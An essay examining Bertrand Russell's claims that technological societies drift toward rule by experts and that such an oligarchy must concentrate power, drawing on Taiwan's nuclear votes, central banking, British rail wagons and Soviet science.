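# Whether technological societies drift toward rule by experts, and whether such an oligarchy must concentrate power

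## What does it mean to say that experts rule?

Technocracy is government in which the people who make decisions are chosen for their technical knowledge, rather than by election, birth or wealth. Hardly any state has practised it in a pure form. A more common worry is that societies drift toward it without choosing to. As they come to depend on science and large organisations, decisions pass to the few who understand how these work, and elections continue but decide less. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made a version of this argument between 1924 and 1953, and added that such a ruling group would tend to acquire every important kind of power. Similar fears now appear in the debate about advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the work that today needs skilled people.

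### A vote on a nuclear plant

On 23 August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on whether its Maanshan nuclear plant, whose last reactor had shut down that May, should go on running once the "competent authority" had confirmed that it saw "no safety concerns". World Nuclear News reported in *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* that 74% of valid votes were in favour, but that turnout was just under 30% and the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

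If the proposal had passed, the reactors would still have stayed off until the Nuclear Safety Commission, the state regulator, gave its approval, and very few of Taiwan's twenty million voters could have checked its reasoning about the ageing or earthquake resistance of a forty-year-old plant. Critics called the vote a waste of time for this reason, as Dawn reported in *Taiwanese vote against restarting nuclear plant* (2025). Ten days before the vote, President Lai Ching-te pointed out that neither the commission nor Taipower, the state-owned power company, had begun any safety assessment, so the public lacked the information it needed to judge (Taipei Times, 2025).

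The failed vote did not stop the technical process either. Taipower applied in March 2026 to renew the plant's licence, and by September the commission had finished reviewing the restart plan, with further inspections to come and a restart possible from 2028 (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). On 28 November 2026, voters faced a different kind of question, whether to abandon the government's "nuclear-free homeland" policy. About 62% said yes in the preliminary count, and this time the proposal cleared the threshold (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The result does not restart any plant, and the cabinet's conditions are assured safety, a solution for the waste, and social consensus (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

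Voters can decide whether they want nuclear power, but they have to take somebody's word on whether these two reactors can run safely for another twenty years. The engineers at the commission may therefore rule Taiwan's energy policy, depending on what "expert" and "rule" mean.

### Experts, officials, owners and politicians

An expert, here, is someone whose judgement on a technical matter most people cannot check. A bad expert still counts, since the public cannot tell the difference. This definition also makes expertise narrow. *The Role of Experts and Science in Democracy* (2023), a page in an online notebook, is by a writer with a doctorate in physics who admits to having no idea which approaches to nuclear fusion look promising. On most questions a government faces, nearly all experts are in the same position as the rest of the public.

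An official holds executive power in an organisation and may know very little about its business. Russell, in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), joked that all the Ministry of Agriculture knew about mangel-wurzels, a kind of beet, was how to spell them. An owner holds the property the organisation uses and usually has the right to appoint the people who run it. A politician holds or seeks public office by winning support, which in a democracy mostly means votes.

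These roles overlap. Lai is an official as president and a politician as chairman of the ruling party. An engineer who designs a reactor, founds and runs a company to build it, keeps most of the shares and then wins a seat in parliament is an expert, an owner, an official and a politician. If she gets her way over where the next plant goes, the reason may be her knowledge, her money or her votes, and it is a case of expert rule only if the reason is her knowledge. A cabinet full of engineers is therefore weak evidence that experts rule.

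In a 1935 passage reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell distinguished "practical experts" from "the governments and large firms which employ" them, but he did not always keep to this distinction. The people who gain power in his 1952 book are mainly officials. In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), he expected government to fall to "oligarchies, not of birth but of opinion", which sounds more like rule by a political party than by scientists. The philosopher David Papineau, however, summarizes the same book in his *Preface* to a later edition as a forecast that power will pass to a small group of scientific experts. Evidence that officials or party leaders have grown stronger does not by itself show that experts have.

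### When expertise becomes rule

Experts can advise and leave the choice to someone else. They can decide within a mandate, as when a parliament tells a central bank to keep prices stable and lets the bank pick the interest rate. Or they can set the goal, for instance by choosing to put stable prices ahead of jobs. Experts rule when they decide or set goals, but not when they only advise. Deciding within a mandate can be a mild form of rule if the mandate is a delegation, in which someone hands over a decision but keeps, at least in law, the right to take it back.

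Taiwan's nuclear regulator decides within a mandate. The legislature wrote the statute it applies, and changed that statute in May 2025 so that operators can ask to run reactors for sixty years instead of forty. But in applying its mandate, the regulator also sets part of the goal, though nobody asked it to. No reactor is perfectly safe, so a regulator that certifies "no safety concerns" has also judged how much risk is tolerable. An engineer has no better claim to make that judgment than a shopkeeper who lives next to the plant.

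Formal power, the right to decide, also differs from real power, which belongs to whoever's judgement actually settles the matter. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, observed that executive officers can often decide policy even when they have no formal right to do so. His example was the directors of a railway company, whose shareholders could formally vote them out but had no adequate means of organising an opposition. In 1952 Russell gave the further example of British ministers. He thought most of them could not cope with their own civil servants except on party questions that had been prominently before the public.

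One way to find out who has real power is to see who wins a disagreement. In November 2018, Taiwan's voters chose to strike the nuclear phase-out from the Electricity Act, and the clause was removed. But World Nuclear News reports that in January 2019 the economics minister announced there would be no reactor extensions or restarts. The government therefore prevailed on the reactors even though the voters had changed the law. One reason the minister gave was "strong public objection", which is a political reason rather than a technical one. So even when real power lies outside the formal process, experts don't necessarily hold it.

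The test also misses what is probably the most important case. A minister who cannot follow the engineers' reasoning finds nothing to disagree with and approves their recommendation. If that happens every time, the engineers rule, even though no conflict shows up and on paper they only gave advice.

### Oligarchy, technocracy and Russell's question

Russell used "oligarchy" for any system that confines ultimate power to a section of the community, whether the rich, one race, one sex or the members of one party. A system is more oligarchic the larger the share of the population it excludes, with absolute monarchy at the extreme. Because the definition concerns ultimate power, a central bank that parliament could really abolish at any time makes a country somewhat more technocratic without making it an oligarchy. A hereditary aristocracy, on the other hand, is an oligarchy but not a technocracy.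 Russell was worried about the combination of oligarchy and technocracy.

Rule by those who know is an old idea, and for most of its history the people who wrote about it recommended it. Plato wanted philosophers to govern. Henri de Saint-Simon, in early nineteenth-century France, wanted scientists and industrialists to manage society. People usually trace the modern sense of "technocracy" to William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, who in 1919 used it to mean the rule of the people through their servants, the scientists and engineers. During the Depression, Howard Scott and others in the United States built a movement around a plan for technical experts to run the whole continent's economy and for certificates denominated in energy to replace money. Newspapers covered the movement heavily from the middle of 1932 until January 1933, when Scott gave a disappointing radio address and the press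 began to ridicule it. The movement never came near power, which is some evidence that people will not knowingly vote for technocracy. But this does not count against Russell's forecast, since he thought technocracy could arrive without anyone voting for it.

Russell (1872–1970) made his name in mathematical logic before becoming a public controversialist during the First World War. *A Chronology of Russell's Life* records that his protests against the war led to a fine and the loss of his post at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1916, and to five months in prison in 1918. By 1931 he had no academic job and lived by writing for general readers. During the war he had seen how much of a nation's labour, schooling and press a government could turn to a single purpose. He came to see Soviet Russia, which he visited in 1920, as "the most complete example of a scientific society", with the state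 in charge of production, education and the newspapers. He also saw that in mass industry other people directed the working hours of miners and railwaymen almost entirely. In *Icarus*, his reply to a hopeful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he feared that science would serve "to promote the power of dominant groups". Papineau thinks that Russell, like many others in those years, underestimated how resilient liberal democracy would prove.

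### Two claims that can come apart

Russell's argument contains two claims, and it is easy to run them together.

The drift claim is that technological societies move toward rule by experts even where democratic forms survive. Russell came close to it in 1924, when he wrote that real democratic control tends to shrink even as formal democracy grows, "except on a few questions which rouse strong popular passions". In 1931 he compared the coming oligarchies to the rule of Augustus, who kept the forms of the Roman republic while holding power himself.

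The concentration claim is that an oligarchy based on technical knowledge must gather political, economic and military power into one centre. This is the argument of the 1952 book, in which organisations merge until nearly all of them are part of the state. Robert Michels, Max Weber and James Burnham, the best-known theorists of elite and bureaucratic power in the same half-century, reached similar conclusions through different arguments.

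A country might have a central bank that sets interest rates, one agency that licenses medicines, another that licenses reactors, and competing firms that employ most of the engineers. Suppose no ordinary voter can check any of these bodies, and none of them can give orders to the rest. Experts then rule the country through separate bodies, so the drift claim is true there but the concentration claim is false.

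A single ruler could also control the army, the factories and the press, and hire and discard experts at will. Stalin's government came close. It executed the engineer Peter Palchinsky in 1929 and put other leading engineers on trial the following year. Power was highly concentrated, and technical knowledge did not protect those who had it. Such a state does not test the concentration claim, which is about oligarchies that rest on knowledge. That claim could be correct even if experts never take over, as a warning about what would follow if they did. But a highly centralised state is not automatically evidence for the view of Russell, whose favourite example was the Soviet Union.

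### Three senses of "inevitable"

How strong are these claims meant to be? Russell's wording varied a good deal.

Russell sometimes claimed that a development was bound to happen whatever anyone did. In 1952 he called the increased power of officials "an inevitable result" of the organisation that scientific technique brings, whatever the politics of the country. By "scientific technique" he meant the use of science in production, administration, war, education and propaganda. One lasting counterexample would refute a claim that something is inevitable in this sense. He did not think it equally inevitable that officials would escape control, and he called finding ways to control them one of the most important political problems of the time.

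Elsewhere he used "inevitable" to mean that a thing is bound to happen unless people resist. He wrote that the tendency of organisations to merge is "inevitable unless consciously combated". Only a country that did nothing to resist this tendency and still escaped it would be a counterexample. Such cases are scarce, because most democracies have done something, if only by dividing powers in a constitution. This makes the claim hard to refute, but also fairly uninformative until someone says how much resistance is enough.

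Sometimes Russell meant only that something was more likely than not. In 1924, he wrote that "it would seem probable" that governments would gain still more power over the next fifty years or so. A single exception would not refute such a forecast, and testing it requires counting many cases.

Russell could slide from one sense to another within a few lines. In 1952 he wrote that organisations merge unless people combat the tendency, then immediately concluded that a scientific oligarchy is "accordingly" bound to become totalitarian, dropping the "unless". The step may be justified, because once an oligarchy holds power, there may be nobody left who can combat the tendency. But that claim needs its own argument, and it would apply only to societies where the oligarchy is already in place.

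## Why did Russell think the public could not control its experts?

Russell built his case for the drift claim in two stages. In *Icarus* (1924), he attributed the drift to organisation. People who depend on railways, mines and newspapers have to act in large groups, and a few people run each group. This argument depends very little on what those few people know. Russell introduced knowledge seven years later, in *The Scientific Outlook*, where he added that voters cannot follow many of the questions on which their lives depend. Either argument could be true without the other, and they support slightly different conclusions.

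### Railways, telegraphs and newspapers

Russell thought science both pushes people into large organisations and makes it possible to run those organisations from one place. People need large organisations partly because equipment is expensive. A railway needs a great deal of capital before it carries any passengers, and no family or workshop can build one. Selling on a large scale is also cheaper than selling on a small one, so many industries come close to having only one business per country.

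Central control was hard before the telegraph. A provincial governor in an ancient empire decided almost everything himself, because the capital could restrain him only by civil war. Ambassadors often had to act without waiting for orders from home. A government can now send orders by telegraph and, if somebody disobeys, troops by rail.

Similarly, Russell thought opinion had become easier to direct. Printing one newspaper with a huge circulation costs far less than printing many small ones, so readers all over a country get the same news. State-trained teachers give children much the same lessons. And since industry needs fewer people to produce necessities, more can work in advertising, the press and politics.

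Russell did not want to undo all this. He admitted to "a temperamental leaning to anarchism" but believed that an industrial society needed a good deal more organisation than it had in 1924. He was annoyed that people argued for or against organisation as such. He compared them to two parties disagreeing about how warm a room should be, one wanting absolute zero and the other the melting point of iron. Sensible people would ask how much organisation they want and of what kind, and to answer that they would need a way to measure it.

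### How much of a life do organisations decide?

Russell's measure was the intensity of organisation. If the orders or advice of groups determine *g* of the *n* things a person does, the intensity for that person is *g*/*n*. For a community, it is the average over the members.

Russell compared a railwayman or miner with an illiterate peasant who owns his land, but he gave no numbers. The following numbers are invented, for a peasant and a factory worker who each do a hundred things of some consequence in a week.

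| Kind of act | Peasant: total | Peasant: decided by groups | Worker: total | Worker: decided by groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 5 | 50 | 48 |
| Getting food and goods | 15 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Bringing up children | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| News, politics, religion | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Family and leisure | 10 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| **All acts** | **100** | **9** | **100** | **70** |

The peasant's intensity is 9% and the worker's is 70%. A district with ninety such peasants and ten such workers has an average of about 15%. If seventy of the peasants move into factories, the average rises to about 58%, even though neither farm life nor factory life has changed. The average can also rise without anyone changing jobs, when an organisation takes over more of its members' lives, as the state does in wartime.

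The measure overstates the peasant's independence, though, because Russell left out the unconscious effects of groups, such as custom. Village opinion may settle when the peasant sows, whom he marries and what he dares to say about the priest, but all of this counts as self-direction as long as nobody gives him an order or advice. Some of the gap between 9% and 70% therefore comes from counting instructions but not custom.

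Intensity also does not depend on who gives the instructions. Russell's definition covers orders that reach a person "through democratic decisions or executive officers". A worker in a factory where everybody votes on everything could still have an intensity of 70%. Because high intensity does not amount to oligarchy, Russell needed a separate argument for oligarchy, about what goes on inside organisations.

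### More votes, less control

Russell thought every organisation mixes democracy, oligarchy and monarchy to some degree. Executives who decide policy in practice, like his railway directors, may still need the members' votes to stay in office. But if they also control what the members hear, they can count on those votes. He thought party leaders were growing stronger for this reason as printed propaganda became more important. He also described the American railroad president as "almost a monarch".

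As an organization grows, its members can have less chance of getting rid of a bad leader, even if more of them can vote. A hypothetical railway union has two hundred members in one town in 1880. Only the skilled men can vote, but they all meet in the same hall, and anyone who thinks the secretary is a fool can tell them so. By 1920 the union has two hundred thousand members across the country, and all of them can vote for the national executive. But the executive edits the union's journal, so a critic who wants to reach the same readers has to print and post two hundred thousand letters at his own expense.

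On Russell's argument, formal democracy can grow while real control shrinks. In 1918, six years before he wrote, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over twenty-one and most women over thirty. His argument implies that each vote carried less influence than it would have in a smaller and looser society, not that the new votes were worthless.

Russell's argument depends partly on the fact that in 1924 the people at the centre could reach everybody cheaply and their critics could not. An invention that let critics publish as cheaply as executives would weaken this part of the argument, but somebody would still have to run things from day to day.

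Russell had been more hopeful a year earlier. *The Prospects of Industrial Civilization* (Russell and Russell, 1923), written with his second wife, Dora, linked oligarchy in industry mainly to the early stages of development. A poor country that industrialises has to move people from immediately useful work to building railways, which makes ordinary people poorer for a while. Workers in control would refuse to accept this, much as English workers had once broken the machines in the mills. They concluded that self-government in industry was impossible in Russia but "perfectly possible in England". An oligarchy that rests on poverty should loosen as a country gets richer, but there is no reason to expect this of the one in *Icarus*, because richer countries have more railways and newspapers.

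The few who rule in *Icarus* are company directors, party leaders and the men who control armaments and raw materials. They use technical knowledge but are not experts themselves. Russell expected scientists to lose control even of their own projects. He wrote that if eugenists persuaded a government to breed better people, ordinary officials would run the scheme and breed the sort of people officials admire, so prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation.

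### What voters cannot know

The freely available scan of Russell's *The Scientific Outlook* is a 1954 printing of the 1949 second edition. Russell wrote in a prefatory note that he had made no important changes and had only corrected "topical allusions", and Papineau puts the number of altered phrases at about half a dozen. But that edition mentions atomic bombs and the defeat of Nazi Germany, so the wording of any one sentence may be post-war. The forecast itself predates the war. *Science and Knowledge* (1931), the Spectator's review of the first edition, describes the book's planned government by scientific experts, "possibly under the cover of a plutocracy or democracy".

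Early in the book Russell describes a patient whose doctor gives him advice on diet. The doctor may have weighed all the evidence, but the patient has no time to do so, and relies on his belief that the doctor is scientific rather than on science itself. Russell thought most people accept most well-established knowledge in this way, and that they are usually right to trust it. He made an exception for subjects on which experts have strong feelings. Doctors had demanded more evidence for using anaesthetics in childbirth than they would have demanded against it, and eminent students of the skull had strained to prove that women were stupider than men.

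Chapter XIII, "The Individual and the Whole", turns this dependence into an argument about government. Together with *Icarus*, it comes to something like this:

1. A society that uses scientific technique needs large organisations, and these decide a growing share of what people do.
2. In a large organisation, officials hold executive power, whatever the rules provide about votes.
3. Many vital questions are too technical for the ordinary voter to understand.
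4. Voters are not on the spot at the moment when somebody has to decide.
5. People who neither understand a question nor are present when it comes up cannot control those who settle it.
6. The people who rise to power are energetic and free from doubt, and will not refrain from using their power merely to leave room for other people's initiative.

Russell concluded that officials and experts largely control events, whether or not a government is democratic in form, and that they interfere more and more in other people's lives.

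Russell did not lay out the argument this way, and he never stated the fifth premise, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it. He wrote that experts "must inevitably" gain "a considerable measure" of control, which is less than complete control, so elections could still matter.

### Central banks and railway wagons

The more important of Russell's two examples is currency and credit. Many respected experts, he wrote, thought that mishandled monetary policy was causing "incalculable misery", but nobody could put the question to the electorate "except in some passionate and unscientific form". William Jennings Bryan tried in 1896, when he ran as the Democratic candidate for president of the United States and campaigned for the free coinage of silver. Russell commented that Bryan's voters would have supported him whatever issue he had picked. The only option left was to convince the officials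 who ran the great central banks. If those officials were honest and followed tradition, the community could not control them, because "if they are mistaken very few people will know it".

Millions of people felt the Depression, but a man who had lost his job in 1931 could not tell whether the cause was the central bank, a tariff or his employer's bad judgement. Without being able to trace the harm to a decision, he could not punish anyone for it at the polls.

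However, the example is poor evidence that those who understand the system come to run it. Russell thought the people in charge of the banks were mistaken, and those who understood the problem were writing articles from outside. King (2007), in *Popular Philosophy and Popular Economics*, a study of Russell's economics, points out that Russell's complaint about the "barbaric" reliance on gold echoes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had called the gold standard "a barbarous relic". Keynes and his allies had the better theory but little power in 1931. Russell went further in a 1934 article that King quotes, writing that the very rich had been in control under President Hoover and "do not understand their own economic system".

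Policy could also change without anyone persuading the bankers. A run on the pound forced Britain off the gold standard on 21 September 1931, twelve days before the Spectator's review came out. In another article, probably also from 1934, Russell described two schools of economists who gave opposite advice about the Depression, one to cut public spending and the other to increase it. The British government took the first course and the American government the second. So when experts disagreed, politicians with no special knowledge of economics had to choose between them. President Roosevelt, unlike central bankers, had to win elections, which gave the public some influence over the choice, though not exactly control.

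Russell's second example concerns goods wagons. In America, he wrote, the railways owned all the wagons, which were of a standard size and could carry forty tons. In England everything was "higgledy-piggledy", and the use of privately owned wagons caused great waste. Fixing this would have reduced freight charges and helped consumers. But no party could fight an election on it, since there would be no obvious gain to the railway companies or the railway workers. If a uniform system ever came, it would be imposed by government officials rather than result from democratic demand.

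Russell thought that everyone who had compared Britain and America knew the American system to be "infinitely superior". Economic historians were still arguing about it seventy years later. Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, defended the small coal wagon as sensible because it replaced costly distribution by road, which saved money outside the railway. Scott, in *Technical and Institutional Interrelatedness in British Rail Coal Haulage*, replied that Van Vleck had considerably underestimated the system's costs and that the small private wagons wasted resources. If Scott is right, Russell was too, but a voter in 1931 who doubted that the American system was better would not have been simply ignorant.

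Even if Russell was right about the waste, voters' ignorance does not explain why it lasted. Anybody can see that one large wagon may be cheaper to run than four small ones. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, blames scattered ownership, long-lived equipment that only worked with other equipment of the same kind, and the political need to compensate the owners, which made wholesale reform financially unattractive. Russell's own explanation was also about interests. Each consumer stood to gain a little, and no organised group stood to gain much. That is a weakness of democracy, but it would remain even if every voter had expert knowledge of railways.

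Reform eventually came by a roughly democratic route. Labour won the 1945 election on a programme that included public ownership of inland transport, and the Transport Act 1947 transferred the private wagons to the state, although the 1949 edition still describes them as privately owned. Presumably very few people voted Labour because of coal wagons, so Russell was right that the issue could not decide an election. It didn't have to, because the broad policy voters had chosen covered the wagons.

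### Why socialism would not help

By 1931 Russell thought that a scientific society would be "just as oligarchic" under socialism or communism as under capitalism. Ordinary voters do not learn how to run a power station when the state buys it, so the same kind of people still make the decisions. Many of Russell's readers on the left would have blamed private ownership instead. He had earlier taken a similar view in *Icarus*, where he wrote that as long as economic power stayed in private hands there would be no liberty "except for the few who control those sources".

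Russell suspected that socialism might be worse than capitalism. A socialist state puts economic and political power in the same hands, organises economic life more completely, and has tighter control of publicity, so it can decide what people know. This argument goes beyond expertise and relies on his wider view that organisations tend to merge into the state. Another reason, which he left out, is that under capitalism a customer who doesn't know why her car keeps breaking down can buy a different make next time, as long as there is a second manufacturer.

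The Spectator's reviewer objected that Marxist theory and communist practice were firmly opposed to a society divided into classes in this way. This objection is weak because Russell's argument is about what voters can know and do, and a government's official opposition to classes doesn't give them the knowledge or the opportunity to control experts. The reviewer also pointed out that no science yet existed that could breed or educate a scientific elite. This counts against the later chapters, in which the rulers select their successors in infancy, but the argument in Chapter XIII requires only that some people happen to understand the machinery better than their neighbours.

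Russell did not give up on socialism, and perhaps did not regard his conclusion as final. King notes that in 1964 Russell was still recommending Guild Socialism, in which the workers in each industry would largely run it themselves, as a way to curb "powerful officials".

### The Merovingian kings

Chapter XIII explains why the public cannot control its rulers. In Chapter XIV, "Scientific Government", Russell tells a story about how experts might take over from those rulers.

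Russell's scenario starts with a world war that leaves either Russia or the United States supreme. The victors set up a world government and, unable to do everything themselves, delegate much of their power to experts. In time the rulers grow soft and lazy, and the experts become the real government. The Merovingian kings of the Franks lost power in a similar way. Their chief household officers, the mayors of the palace, came to govern in their name, until one of them took the crown in 751. At first the experts take some account of public opinion, but later they choose new members by examinations, intelligence tests and tests of willpower. They may keep the forms of democracy and let the politicians and the rich imagine that they are cleverly in charge.

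Russell introduced this as one of several possibilities that are "easy to imagine". After telling it, he called it "a fancy picture" and added that what really happens will probably be something nobody can foresee. It is therefore fairer to read it as an account of how delegation might go wrong than as a failed prediction. That account is still worth checking, and it depends mostly on laziness. The mayors of the palace ruled because they had land, followers and command of the army, and because the kings let them, not because they had mastered a subject that was too hard for the kings. A hard-working king could have followed what they were doing, however hard it might have been to stop them.

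The same chapter describes a ruler who did take power back. Napoleon appointed the great mathematician Laplace to his government, found him incompetent and quickly dismissed him. Napoleon could not have checked Laplace's astronomy, but he could see that the ministry was badly run. Russell would have to combine the Merovingian story with the knowledge gap from the previous chapter to make it a story about experts. Then even an energetic ruler could not take power back, because she could only replace her experts with others whom she understood no better.

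Voters could still play experts off against each other unless the experts acted together. Russell simply assumed that they would form "a close corporation", but the argument about voters' knowledge gives no reason to expect this. A chemist is no better than a shopkeeper at judging a monetary economist's claims, and has no obvious reason to side with the economist.

Russell quoted at length from a September 1930 editorial in the journal *Nature* as evidence that the idea was not mere fantasy. Its writer wanted scientists to accept "responsibility for the control of the forces" their work had released, and thought that civilisation must not leave administration to people with no first-hand knowledge of science. The writer's best examples were committees of experts under the League of Nations, which had drawn up the schemes that saved Austria from bankruptcy and settled a million and a half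 refugees, but these committees had only advisory powers. The editorial shows that some scientists wanted to govern. But its writer also complained of "the relative impotence of scientific workers in national affairs", which suggests that the drift was not far advanced in 1930.

### Which premises does the conclusion need?

Russell's argument could most easily do without its premise about who rises to power. He granted that the new rulers would probably be honourable, industrious and well informed, but denied that they would hold back, because power that is not inherited goes to people who are "energetic and untroubled by doubt". This premise concerns how rulers use their power, and a public that could not control its officials would still be unable to if they were all modest. The premise is also hard to reconcile with rule by experts, because scientists are trained to doubt, and if doubters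 do not rise, many of the best scientists will not rise either. Russell's own model of the person who would create the scientific society was Lenin.

The claims about organisation are enough to explain how an oligarchy could arise, even if voters were experts themselves. Suppose every voter had a doctorate in engineering and another in economics. A handful of officials would still decide what to do when a bank was about to fail on a Sunday night, and a union's executive would still edit its journal. Better-educated voters would be harder to fool afterwards, but they would be judging decisions that other people had already taken. That would still be rule by officials, which is all that *Icarus* predicted.

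Knowledge alone gives experts much less power than large organisations do. Villagers may depend on a single doctor whose prescriptions nobody can check, and a bad one could do them a lot of harm. But she cannot tax them, conscript them or close their school, and they are free to ignore her. She would rule only if some organisation made her advice binding. Russell therefore needs large organisations to explain why anyone has so much power, and the knowledge gap to explain why experts hold some of it and why it is so hard to take away.

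Russell's remaining premise, which he never stated, is that people cannot control what they do not understand. This is too strong as a general rule. A taxi firm's owner who knows nothing about engines can still dismiss a mechanic whose repairs keep failing. Such control works when failures are easy to see and to trace to someone, but it works badly when the damage is slow, is spread thinly over many people, or has several possible causes. The damage from monetary policy in 1931 had all three features, so Russell's argument is most convincing there.

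## Why did Russell expect this oligarchy to gather all power, and what did he think could stop it?

Russell needed a separate argument to show that the oligarchy would gather all power, because his argument about voters' knowledge does not establish this. A central banker whom nobody can check still has no say over the army or the schools. Russell set out the separate argument most fully in chapters II to IV of *The Impact of Science on Society*, which grew out of lectures at Ruskin College, Oxford.

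### From dependence to the total state

Russell began with how much people in an industrial society depend on one another. Even a Canadian farmer's income in 1952 depended on wars in Europe and the exchange rate of the pound, because he produced everything for export. Russell had once lived in an American farmhouse that ran entirely on electricity, and he found it almost intolerable when blizzards brought down the wires. If somebody had cut off the power because the household had rebelled, he wrote, "we should soon have had to give in".

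The people who run such organisations therefore have a control over everyone else that no landlord had over a peasant, so an oligarchy that uses scientific technique has more power than any earlier oligarchy could have had. Russell added that organisations tend to merge until nearly all of them belong to the state. Whoever controls the state then has every important form of power, which is what he meant by "totalitarian".

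Russell thought the population could not undo this concentration of power once it had happened. A government that owns all the paper decides what people can print, and one that runs all the schools can close children's minds to anything unorthodox. If it also distributes the food, its power is absolute for as long as the police and the army obey. Russell thought their obedience would be easy to secure because soldiers only have to live better than the average worker, and so "the very evils of the system help to give it stability". If double a worker's ration keeps a soldier loyal, a government that cuts workers' rations can cut soldiers' rations too and still keep their loyalty.

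In this last step, Russell assumes that soldiers compare themselves with workers as if workers were strangers, when many soldiers have parents and sisters in the factories. He also assumes that privilege is enough to make soldiers shoot. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were about as privileged as Soviet soldiers could be, yet they declined to storm the Russian parliament when Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991. Russell had allowed that a revolution could succeed if a considerable part of the armed forces supported it, but he underestimated how easily a government could lose the loyalty of that many soldiers.

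### World dominion and the flying island

Russell had reached a similar conclusion twice before, with different arguments. In chapter XII of *The Scientific Outlook*, he expected rival oligarchies of opinion to fight until one won control of the world and made it as completely organised as the Soviet Union. His reasons were partly military and partly economic. Aircraft had made revolt difficult unless airmen and chemists joined it, so a prudent government would look after both groups. Modern factories could produce more than the world needed, but competition and war turned the surplus into poverty, and he thought only a world-wide organisation of credit and industry could prevent that.

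Russell saw some benefits in this. The world state would abolish war and unemployment, and almost everyone would live to old age. But it would stop the general public from reading *Hamlet*, on the ground that the play glorifies private murder. Serious students of history could apply for a permit.

In *Power*, Russell (1938) thought that a technically trained oligarchy controlling aeroplanes, navies, power stations and motor transport could set up a dictatorship with "almost no conciliation of subjects". He compared this to Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*, whose king deals with a rebellious province by hovering between it and the sun. Similarly, a union of technologists could encourage a region to depend on electric light and heat, then switch them off. Russell expected such men to be unusually cold, because they had learned their trade on machines and would see people as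 they saw machines.

The rulers in this passage are technicians themselves, so it is one of the few places where Russell combines the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts with the claim that such an oligarchy must concentrate power. But he called this dictatorship "feasible", which does not mean he thought it likely. Although the technologists could do without the public's consent, they would still need the consent of their many pilots, drivers, stokers and electricians, any of whom might have relatives in the region about to lose its electricity.

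### Why more power need not mean one centre

Even if Russell was right about dependence, and every modern oligarchy has more power than any ancient one, there need not be only one oligarchy. In the invented example of the factory worker, groups decide 70 of the worker's hundred acts in a week. If those groups are a private firm, a local school board, a party, a newspaper and a few shops, none of them can use the others to punish disobedience. But if the state owns the firm, the school, the newspaper and the shops, it decides nearly all 70.

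Russell's argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that organisations merge. He mostly asserted this in the 1952 book, but he had argued for it in *Power*. He wrote that as firms grow, the state must either take over their functions or give way to companies strong enough to defy it, which then become the real state. Either way, "economic and political power must become unified".

This leaves out a state that taxes, regulates and sometimes breaks up its large firms without owning or obeying them. It also treats "vast private enterprises" as though they acted together, when a steel company and a railway may want opposite things from the government. The economic journalist Samuel Brittan, in a 2004 preface to *Power*, thought Russell had picked up the common 1930s belief that capitalism was heading for ever larger trusts. Brittan pointed to the half century of increasing competition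 after the Second World War. That is a fair reply to Russell's forecast, although Brittan wrote before the largest technology companies came close to their present size.

War was a better reason for Russell to expect power to concentrate. Large groups usually beat small ones, so wars tend to make states larger, and he blamed war more than anything else for the excessive power of modern governments. He also thought people stop criticising their leaders when they have an enemy. In 1942 he employed a part-time gardener in Pennsylvania who also worked in a munitions factory. The gardener was delighted when his union won the right to keep non-members out. A little later the union raised its dues and spent all the extra money on the secretary's salary. The gardener would not complain in public, because it would have looked like treachery while the union was fighting the employers.

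The story shows how a leader escapes control inside one organisation, but not how two organisations become one, since the union and the employers remained separate as long as they were fighting. War between states is different, because a government at war has a motive and an excuse to direct industry, labour and the press. But this means concentration depends on the risk of war, and a technological society at peace might avoid it.

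Third, Russell thought the only vital form of oligarchy in his time was a party that claims the right to rule because its creed is true, as in Soviet Russia. Anyone who questions the creed questions that right, so the party has to control the press and the universities, and scientific technique helps it do so.

I find this the most convincing of the three as an account of Soviet Russia, but it explains the concentration of power by dogma rather than by technical knowledge. Engineers who rule because they can keep the electricity running don't obviously need to ban novels. They might come to resemble the party if their authority depended on never being wrong in public, and Russell had already noticed that doctors reacted badly to evidence against them. Without an added assumption of this kind, the 1952 argument shows only that a party that already controls the army and the police will use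 technique to take control of everything else.

### Quarrels among the powerful

Russell thought England had once escaped an oligarchy because its ruling groups quarrelled. In the early nineteenth century, landowners and industrialists both lived off badly paid labour, but landowners were indignant about the treatment of factory workers, and industrialists about that of the rural poor. Together they passed the Factory Acts, which limited working hours, and in 1846 repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Democracy came later and, Russell thought, made some economic justice unavoidable.

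The quarrel helped workers because each side had its own source of power. A landowner who voted for shorter factory hours did not lose his land. In Soviet Russia, a manager who sided with the peasants against the party could lose his post, his flat and his life, because the party controlled all three. Russell expected quarrels in dictatorships too, but less useful ones. Rulers who encourage initiative in the people just below them risk a palace revolution, and late Roman emperors always had a motive to kill their most successful generals. Quarrels can therefore keep power divided, but they do much less to divide it once it has been concentrated.

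### Would dictatorships fall behind in science?

Russell put more faith in rivalry between countries. He thought that if two countries had equal resources, the freer one was almost certain to develop better weapons before long. In his view, Hitler might have won the war if he had been able to tolerate Jewish physicists, and Stalin had reduced the Soviet harvest by backing Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Russell thought it highly probable that the Soviet government would soon interfere with nuclear physics too. If there was no war for fifteen years, he expected dictatorship to have left Soviet military science "very markedly inferior" to that of the West by then.

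The forecast went wrong almost at once. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel nine months later, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. In 1957 it flew the first intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sergei Korolev, who led both projects, had earlier spent six years as a prisoner, some of them designing aircraft and rockets under guard. When Russell's fifteen years ended in 1967, the United States had more long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union could destroy American cities and was building missiles rapidly.

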